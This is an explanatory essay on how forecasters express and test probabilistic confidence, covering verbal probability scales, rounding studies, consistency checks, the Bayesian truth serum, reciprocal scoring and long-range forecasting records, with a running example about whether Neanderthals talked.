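Publishing definitions of terms such as "very likely" does not fully prevent readers from misinterpreting them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to put numbers on the terms in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it was meant to convey and "very unlikely" a higher one. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each term, readers' answers moved closer to the official figures and differed more clearly from one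 term to another.

Mastrandrea and colleagues say there is evidence that readers also interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Numbers have a related problem. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so their guidance suggests giving both figures.

Misreading a term can reduce accuracy much more than using a coarse scale does. Suppose a well-calibrated analyst is 92% confident of a claim and writes "very likely". A reader who knows Directive 203 and takes the middle of its range for that term will assume 87.5%. Under the Brier score, this adds 0.045², or about 0.002, to the reader's expected error. A reader who thinks "very likely" means 65% adds 0.27², or about 0.073, which is 36 times as much.

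### What rounding costs

Finer steps are worth having only if people can use them. If someone's 60% claims come true as often as their 70% claims, merging the two loses nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested whether people can use finer steps by studying 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments that a US government research agency ran between 2011 and 2015.

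The forecasters had all given percentages. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few steps and moved every forecast to the midpoint of its step. With three equal steps, for example, a forecast of 70% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much this worsened the Brier score on each question. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers treated the 380 questions as their sample rather than the individual forecasts.

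The numbers of steps were chosen to match real practice. Phrases such as "we assess" imply only that a claim is more likely true than false, which amounts to two steps. Low, moderate and high confidence make three steps if readers treat them as probabilities. Official lists of terms have seven. An earlier American list used steps of equal width, while Directive 203 uses narrower steps at the ends.

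| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Two steps | Three steps | Seven equal steps | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | +31.4% | +11.8% | +1.9% | +0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +15.0% | +5.9% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | +48.6% | +17.8% | +3.3% | +0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +562.0% | +236.1% | +40.4% | +6.1% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. Rounding made every group less accurate, but the loss shrank quickly as the number of steps grew. An ordinary forecaster got most of the benefit from moving from two or three steps to seven. Beyond that, exact percentages improved the average score by less than 1% over the current intelligence terms.

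### Why the best forecasters lose most

The 562% increase is partly the result of dividing by a very small number. A well-calibrated person with a credence of *p* should expect a squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Replacing *p* with a midpoint *m* adds (*p* − *m*)² to that expected error. On a two-step scale, forecasts of 2% and 40% both become 25%.

| Original forecast | Expected error | Expected error after rounding | Increase |
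|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0725 | 270% |
| 40% | 0.2400 | 0.2625 | 9% |

The rounding adds 0.053 to the first error and 0.023 to the second. The first increase is a little over twice the second, but nearly thirty times as large as a percentage of the original error. Superforecasters had many forecasts like the first because they were often close to certain and right.

The 562% is an average of the percentage increases on separate questions, and it is raised by questions on which the superforecasters had almost no error. It cannot be the rise in their overall average score, because that would take the score from 0.093 to about 0.62. Two-step rounding turns every forecast into 25% or 75%, so the worst possible squared error is 0.75², or about 0.56. The superforecasters' median increase was 142%. Applied to their median score of 0.032, this would give about 0.077, which is still better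 than the median of 0.121 for all forecasters before rounding.

A reader who hears only that something is "unlikely" still cannot tell a superforecaster's 2% from a 40%, and that difference could change a decision about a disaster. The example also explains why the current intelligence terms did better than seven equal steps. The directive's terms round 2% to 3%, whereas equal steps round it to about 7%.

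### How many steps people can use

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many steps each question needed by rounding its forecasts into more and more steps until the typical loss of accuracy was too small to detect. The 375 questions needed 6.1 steps on average, but 42% of them needed more than seven. When they applied the same method to individuals, they found that the average superforecaster could use 11.3 steps.

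These figures are safer to read as minimums for the questions and people in the data than as fixed limits of human judgment. A researcher with more forecasts can detect smaller losses, so the same person may seem able to use more steps only because they answered more questions.

Kent had divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who were happy to give odds, and "poets", who were not. Both groups might benefit from a fine scale, because neither education nor skill with numbers had a detectable relation to how many steps people could use once the researchers took overall accuracy into account. People with more practice or training could use more steps. Those whom the project had randomly chosen for an hour of training in probability could use about 0.65 more steps than those who had none.

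The study only simulated the rounding, so nobody knows how these people would have done if they had chosen words in the first place. The calculation also assumes that readers take every term to mean the exact midpoint of its range, which Budescu's results make doubtful. The actual loss when people read reports that use Directive 203's terms is therefore probably greater than the calculated 0.7%.

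The questions were also limited to those with a clear answer that arrived within the tournament, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. The results held for shorter and longer periods, but those periods were months, not decades. Friedman and colleagues expect people to find the past and present easier to judge than the future, because a forecaster must also allow for how things may change. They had no data to test this, and it seems doubtful for the remote past. Most of the evidence about Neanderthals has disappeared, while a forecaster can look up what happened in North Korea last month.

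### False precision

Many analysts object to numbers because they make a guess look like a measurement. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the most formal American estimates, said in 2007 that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than by reflecting stronger conviction, and suspected that analysts who give such figures rely on gut feeling.

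The tournament results address part of this. The forecasters also relied mostly on judgment, yet the finer differences between their figures were informative. A record of someone's past forecasts can show how informative their gut feelings are.

The objection is stronger where there is no such record. If the researcher writes "78%", readers may think she could defend that figure over 75%, when she could not. But "likely" would not inform them any better, and she can avoid misleading them by stating the number's resilience as well. Coarse terms also exaggerate some small differences. Under Directive 203, for example, a change from 79% to 81% turns "likely" into "very likely".

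A more practical complaint is that analysts will not use a scale they find fussy. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst reports having written and edited thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the directive's framework. The article proposes four categories instead of seven, partly on the grounds that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The directive does not quite require that, since "likely" alone covers 25 points. Judging from the losses for three and seven steps, using four would probably make many forecasters less accurate than they could be. Four may still be better if analysts would use them but ignore the seven. Agencies have also tried more precise estimates. According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment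 in January 1976 that put percentages into two of its main types of report.

Coarse terms can also protect people from overconfidence. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal steps. For forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, this made the average score for all forecasters 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, both improved, the median by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters had evidently given figures too close to 0% or 100%. Superforecasters, whose figures are the most useful, had not, and rounding made their forecasts less accurate in every part of the scale.

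Finally, numbers may affect how people decide. In survey experiments with national security professionals, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Critics had worried about the opposite effect, that a precise figure would make officials too sure of themselves. Greater caution is not always an improvement, though, since some risks are worth taking.

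The same experiments partly supported the critics on another point. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were least accurate. The problem with numbers thus seems to arise more when people produce them than when they read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest that training may correct it, and an organisation that asks for numbers can at least check them against outcomes, which is much harder with a phrase like "a fair chance".

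## Confidence about questions that cannot be checked

An organisation can compare its experts' confidence levels with outcomes only if it learns the outcomes. The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project learned within months whether North Korea had tested a bomb, but a researcher who is 78% confident that Neanderthals talked may never find out whether they did. This is a hard-to-test question, meaning that nobody can check the answer soon enough to be useful, if at all.

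### Why the answer may never come

Some forecasts cannot be checked until far in the future, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. Even then, they can be checked only if they were precise. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, looked at old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast may rely on a statistic that nobody reliably collects by the time the forecast is due to be checked.

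A promise to score people decades from now can also distort what they report. Suppose a forecaster is 30% confident that something will happen by 2050. If it happens at all, it will happen soon, and she will get her score at once. If it doesn't, she has to wait until 2050, and she cares only half as much about a score that far away. If she reports a probability *r*, her expected penalty is

0.3(1 − *r*)² + ½ × 0.7*r*²,

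which is lowest when *r* is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Her impatience gives her a reason to say 46% when she believes 30%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that such preferences affect real forecasts. Most of the forecasts in its data were short-term, and it expects long-term ones to suffer more.

Other questions are about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 if the government had required masks everywhere, because it did not. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* why the effect of a mandate cannot be found by asking forecasters beforehand how many people will die with one and how many without, then taking the difference. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives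 may still expect more deaths if there is a mandate. Forecasters have to be asked what would happen if the mandate began immediately and nothing else changed, and no outcome can settle that question.

Questions about Neanderthal speech have fixed answers, but most of the evidence for them has decayed. New traces may still turn up, so such questions about the past are sometimes more answerable than they seem.

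Some questions have no agreed test. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of experts about computers that might have experiences. Two people could know everything about how such a computer worked and still disagree about whether it felt anything, because they disagree about what would count as evidence.

### "We simply do not know"

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, thought that some matters are uncertain in a way that roulette, life expectancy and even the weather are not. His examples included the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years later. He held that people "simply do not know" about such matters and have no scientific basis for calculating a probability.

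Keynes thought that people in 1937 lacked the evidence to forecast a European war or the price of copper in 1957. He was not objecting that such forecasts could never be scored, since a European war began two years later and anyone can look up the 1957 copper price.

A more recent objection is that a score seems meaningless if nothing could ever count for or against it. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a post about a forecasting tournament, criticizes the long-range answers because they "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti took a stricter position much earlier, assigning probabilities only to things that people can observe and bet on.

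The two objections are independent. A forecast of the price of copper in twenty years is hard to make but easy to score. Now suppose somebody draws a ball from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100 and burns it without looking. Nobody will ever be able to score a credence of 0.6 that the ball was red, but 0.6 is plainly a better credence than 0.1, so a credence can be meaningful even if it can never be scored.

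But everyone can see that the 0.6 came from the urn. When a researcher says she is 78% confident in a claim about Neanderthals, there is no urn to inspect, and readers would normally rely on her track record instead. The lack of a score therefore matters most when the evidence also leaves a lot to judgment, as it often does for questions that are hard to test.

### The reply that decisions imply a confidence

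One common reply is that people can't avoid having some degree of confidence, because they have to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued this in *I don't know*, a conversation he published online in 2006. When the other person asks how many apples are on a tree that neither of them has seen, he says between 10 and 1,000. He would bet a dollar to win a million that the tree has fewer than 20, so he must give that a significant probability whether he admits it or not.

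Yudkowsky accepts that "I don't know" can be a good thing to tell someone who would mistake a guess for knowledge, or who already knows as much as he does. But he calls it "always something to say, not to think". His example is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Someone who says they don't know whether it works still has to either sign up or not.

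*Unknown unknowns*, another LessWrong post, argues against treating "no belief" as a separate state outside the scale of probability. If it were one, a person gathering evidence would at some point have to jump from no belief to a definite level of confidence, and it is hard to see what effect the earlier evidence would have had before the jump. One commenter replies that no jump is needed, because a person could make rough verbal assessments of the evidence after having no view and before having an exact number.

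The kind of uncertainty Keynes described is often named after the economist Frank Knight. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* explains how to put a number on something that nobody alive will see. The post describes a button that gives humanity a chance *p* of surviving for millions of years and otherwise guarantees that it won't. If you would press it at 99.999% but not at 0.001%, your credence that humanity will survive that long without the button lies between those two numbers. This resembles the urn comparison that avoided the problem of unsettled bets. The post concedes that a person's answer may swing between, say, 10% and 90% depending on their mood and the wording of the question. It concludes that much of the dispute is about how wide a range to give.

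Even people who reject forecasts of rare disasters seem to rely on probabilities. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply to critics who would rather guard against catastrophes than estimate how likely they are. People can imagine a disaster arising from almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders, and nobody has the resources to guard against every imagined disaster. Deciding which ones to ignore requires some judgment of how improbable they are.

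These replies show that refusing to give a number does not remove uncertainty, but they are much weaker evidence that the number is worth having.

A decision reveals little about how confident a person is. If cryonics costs £50,000 and someone would value being revived at £1,000,000, they should sign up only if they think it has more than a 5% chance of working. If they refuse, their credence could be 4% or 0.0001%. Some questions, such as whether Neanderthals talked, never affect most people's decisions at all.

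People pressed for a number may also give a poor one. Yudkowsky recommends the principle of indifference for people with no evidence. A commenter on *Unknown unknowns* points out that this makes any yes-or-no question 50/50, and that cryonics would be a great deal at those odds. The commenter is arguing that people who doubt cryonics do have some evidence, but the example also shows that the rule does little to prevent a poor estimate when someone can't say how strong their evidence is.

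Above all, Keynes had already accepted the main premise. In the sentence after "We simply do not know", he wrote that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. He thought that in doing so they overlooked the awkward fact that they did not know. Answering him requires evidence that such probabilities are better than guesses, and when a question cannot be checked, that evidence has to come from something other than outcomes.

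### Checking answers against each other

The rules of probability can expose a conflict between someone's credences even if nobody can check any of the claims.

| Rule | Credences that break it |
|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 78% that Neanderthals talked, 30% that they did not |
| A claim is never more probable than something that follows from it | 78% that they talked, 70% that they were able to talk |
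| The probability of A, times the probability of B if A is true, equals the probability of both | 80% that they talked, 50% that they told stories if they talked, 60% that they did both |

In the last row, the final figure should be 40%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such checks reveal anything about accuracy, using AI systems, which can answer thousands of related questions. The researchers tested eight language models of that year on ten rules like those above, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles and concerned events between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores.

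They measured each inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. Giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation scores 0.01 on this measure, which was their threshold for failing the check. Giving 89% and 1% is also ten points off a total of 100%, but it scores about 0.06 because errors near certainty are easier to exploit.

The more consistent models were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but weak for others. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on other rules, and they became no more accurate. Consistency thus seems to be a result of good forecasting rather than a cause of it.

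Correcting an inconsistency can even make estimates less accurate, as judgments about risk over time show. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Many people underestimate how quickly risk adds up, and some would put the figure close to 1%. Now suppose that someone greatly overestimates the risk for the first five years at 50%, then says 60% for both ten and twenty-five years. Compounding the 50% would give 75% and 97%. If the real risk is low, these consistent figures are much less accurate than the original 60%.

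Anyone who uses consistency as a substitute for an outcome has to assume that the care or understanding that makes people consistent also makes them accurate. Consistency is plausible as a rough filter for forecasters, but it can't identify the right answer, because people with opposite credences can be equally consistent.

### Checking the parts

Another approach is to break a question into parts, some of which can be checked. Suppose a researcher is 60% confident that a new analysis of Neanderthal DNA will confirm the earlier result about language. If it does, she will be 90% confident that Neanderthals talked, and if it does not, she will be 60% confident. Her present confidence that they talked is 78%, the average of these two figures weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

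The analysis will test only the 60% chance she gave to a confirmation, not her 90% or her other 60%, which express how much the DNA reveals about talking. This method assumes that people who judge the parts well also know how the parts relate to the whole, and that relation is often the most doubtful step.

The parts may also be true or false together, like claims in a history book that rest on the same sources, and treating them as independent can be a serious mistake. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* gives an example from the 2008 financial crisis. People in finance had thought it very unlikely that a great many houses would lose value at once, even though house prices were correlated.

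Forecasters of advanced AI face the same difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can be calibrated directly on when machines will match people at most tasks, and recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on milestones six to 24 months away. It describes extending these track records to long-range questions as an open problem.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

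The remaining methods compare people with one another. The simplest version, paying people for giving the most popular answer, would encourage everyone to say what they expect the others to say. To avoid this, the economist and psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than people predicted.

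Suppose a survey asks archaeologists whether they think Neanderthals talked. At first, they all consider it equally likely that 80% of the field would say yes and that 40% would. Each archaeologist then treats their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about how the field divides.

1. For someone who thinks yes, the odds that this is an "80% field" are 80:40, or 2:1. They predict that ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or 67%, will say yes.
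2. For someone who thinks no, the odds are 20:60, or 1:3. They predict that ¼ × 80% + ¾ × 40%, or 50%, will say yes.

The average prediction for "yes" lies between 50% and 67%, so it can't reach 80% or fall as low as 40%.

| | If 80% think yes | If 40% think yes |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 80% | 40% |
| Average prediction for yes | 63% | 57% |
| Share who say no | 20% | 60% |
| Average prediction for no | 37% | 43% |
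| Surprisingly common answer | Yes | No |

People who think the answer is yes believe there is a two-thirds chance that "yes" will be surprisingly common, while those who think it is no believe there is a three-quarters chance that "no" will be. Both groups therefore expect to score best by answering honestly. The full method also rewards good predictions, so that people take predicting seriously too.

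This reasoning assumes that everyone starts with the same view of how opinion might divide and treats their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Real people may do neither, but the method can work in practice. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

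But an honest opinion can be false. If the archaeologists are honest, the survey shows what they think about Neanderthals, which anyone could also learn by trusting what they say.

A related method uses the same two questions to look for the truth. Robin Hanson's blog post *Surprising Popularity* explains that the method treats the answer people choose more often than predicted as more likely to be right, and that those who run it never need to learn the truth. Suppose 60% of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra. Those who say Sydney predict that only 20% of people will say Canberra. Those who say Canberra know the mistake is common, so they predict 40%. The average prediction for Canberra is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%. The actual share is 40%, so the method picks Canberra even though the majority said Sydney.

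The method works because some people know the answer and understand why others get it wrong. Hanson points out that it could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. But where nobody has the inside knowledge that the Canberra group has, a surprisingly popular answer may only show which side underestimates its own numbers.

### Rewarding agreement with other forecasters

Karger and colleagues propose a method called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's forecasts. The organisers recruit people with good records, divide them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully and report what they find, your best strategy is to research it carefully too.

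Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an answer that takes less work than a careful estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are equally stable, because once the forecasters have settled on one, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

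The proposed solution assumes that at least one forecaster always works hard and the others know this, that the prize is large enough to be worth the work, and that everyone believes people who work hard will arrive at the same answer. Under these assumptions, the only way to match the hard worker is to work hard as well. Karger and colleagues add practical safeguards, such as keeping the teams anonymous to prevent collusion and having judges reward well-argued explanations.

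They also consider forecasters who know something the other team may have missed, such as an article in an uncommon language. These forecasters have a reason to ignore what they know, since the other team might not take it into account. But if each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The most questionable assumption is that hard work leads everyone to the truth. In the mathematical model, each forecaster receives a separate signal whose errors are centred on the right answer, so the errors tend to cancel. If everyone relies on the same flawed study, the errors do not cancel. A forecaster who spots the flaw then loses money by saying so, unless she expects the other team to spot it too.

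### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, about things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online took part. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

- One group competed for $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes.
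- The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes, but for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.
- The control group could win $100 only in a random draw.

Participants gave a middle estimate for each quantity and four other figures to show how uncertain they were. The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. (The control group's medians are below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.)

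| Group | People | Middle estimates | All five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes and clearly better than no reward for accuracy. On all five figures, it did somewhat worse than scoring against outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03).

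This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match experts as to match the facts. But the experts here were superforecasters competing for accuracy prizes on questions whose answers would soon be known. On a question that nobody can check, the experts would also be guessing what somebody else will say.

The second study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies if the government adopted it immediately. Eleven of the policies were single measures and two were combinations. The teams worked separately for two weeks, and each member's bonus depended on how close their estimates came to the other team's median.

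The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. Later research partly supports the ranking. For example, it found little benefit from banning only large gatherings, as the forecasters expected, but several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than their high ranking would suggest. Karger and colleagues note that the forecasters had considered a stricter order than most American states imposed.

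Only the forecasts of deaths without any new policy could be compared with an outcome. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The actual 2020 toll was within the range the forecasters considered plausible, and they could have been wrong about the total but right about which policies would help most. Still, their shared expectation was much too low, even though they were careful people with good records and every reason to agree with one another. It would have been easy to mistake their agreement for accuracy.

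In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 who answered said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different, by about 15% on average.

Skill at predicting colleagues' answers may not indicate good judgment about the subject either. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* also predicted how their own group would answer. Their accuracy was largely unrelated to their views on digital minds. Of about 50 correlations tested, four were statistically significant, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests.

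### Whether good records carry over

Reciprocal scoring depends on choosing people with good records, and many readers would simply trust whoever has been right about similar questions. Both approaches assume that skill on questions with quick answers carries over to questions without them.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest test so far. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those asked in 1997 also judged how likely various borders were to change. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. By 2022 all these questions had answers. The table gives average Brier scores across the three periods.

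| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the average frequency of change | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

Both groups were more accurate than the forecast in the last row, which is impressive because nobody at the time could have known how often changes would occur. So long-range forecasts can be informative, even about the kind of political question that Keynes had in mind. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached, and the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

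That pattern suggests that an advantage over short periods is a sign of lasting skill. It is only a hint, because there were just two topics and very few people. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that their scale, which moved in steps of ten percentage points, was too coarse for rare events. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

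The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a more direct test. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some of its 172 questions were about the next few years and others about the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

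Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On two subjects, both groups made large errors in the same direction, so a reader who relied on their agreement would have been misled. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. They also greatly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

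For each of the long-run risks, the correlation between short-run accuracy and the risk people expected by 2100 was close to zero, so a reader can't use these records to decide whom to believe. Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run questions, but nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. There were also only 38 questions, and some of the forecasts shared the same mistakes. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

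Forecasts of rare events may be impossible to check against any record. Suppose one person puts the chance of a certain catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies about a 78% chance of 25 years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 98%. If 25 years do pass without one, the likelihood ratio between the estimates is 0.8, which hardly favours either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say that superforecasters proved themselves on questions with a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer, and that nobody has tested whether the same selection and training work for much rarer events.

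### What could test the Neanderthal figure

The researcher who says 78% can easily start by checking whether her credences are consistent. She should be at least as confident that Neanderthals were able to talk as that they did, and her credences should not depend on the order in which she considers the bones and the genomes. A critic could find inconsistencies like these without knowing anything about Neanderthals. But these checks can't show that 78% is better than 47%, because a colleague who says 47% would pass them too.

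Reciprocal scoring would give a panel of archaeologists a reason to study the evidence closely, which an opinion poll does not. But it would also reproduce any mistake they all shared. A panel in 1975 would probably have relied on a reconstruction of the Neanderthal throat that later work showed to be faulty, and anyone who doubted the method would have had an incentive to hide their doubts. The Bayesian truth serum might be more useful if archaeologists were hiding their real views, for example because one side was unfashionable.

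Her record on similar questions would be better evidence. Some disputes about the remote past do get settled. For example, researchers established that Neanderthals interbred with modern humans once they had recovered enough Neanderthal DNA. If the researcher had written down her credences on twenty such disputes before the evidence settled them, a museum could see how well calibrated she was. But disputes get settled when the answer leaves durable traces, and speech leaves hardly any, so someone could be excellent at judging what DNA will show and still have no special insight into speech.

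The most practical test is probably to check her judgment of each piece of evidence separately. Before anyone scans the next Neanderthal hyoid, she could state how likely it is to have a modern inner structure, and she could make similar forecasts for each new genome. She could also make forecasts about specimens that museums already own but nobody has measured, so she would not have to wait decades for results. If she did well, readers would have reason to trust her judgment of the bones and genomes. They would still have to take her word for the likelihood ratio, because it depends on how often a species that did not talk would have had the same bones, and there is no group of Neanderthals known to have been silent for comparison.
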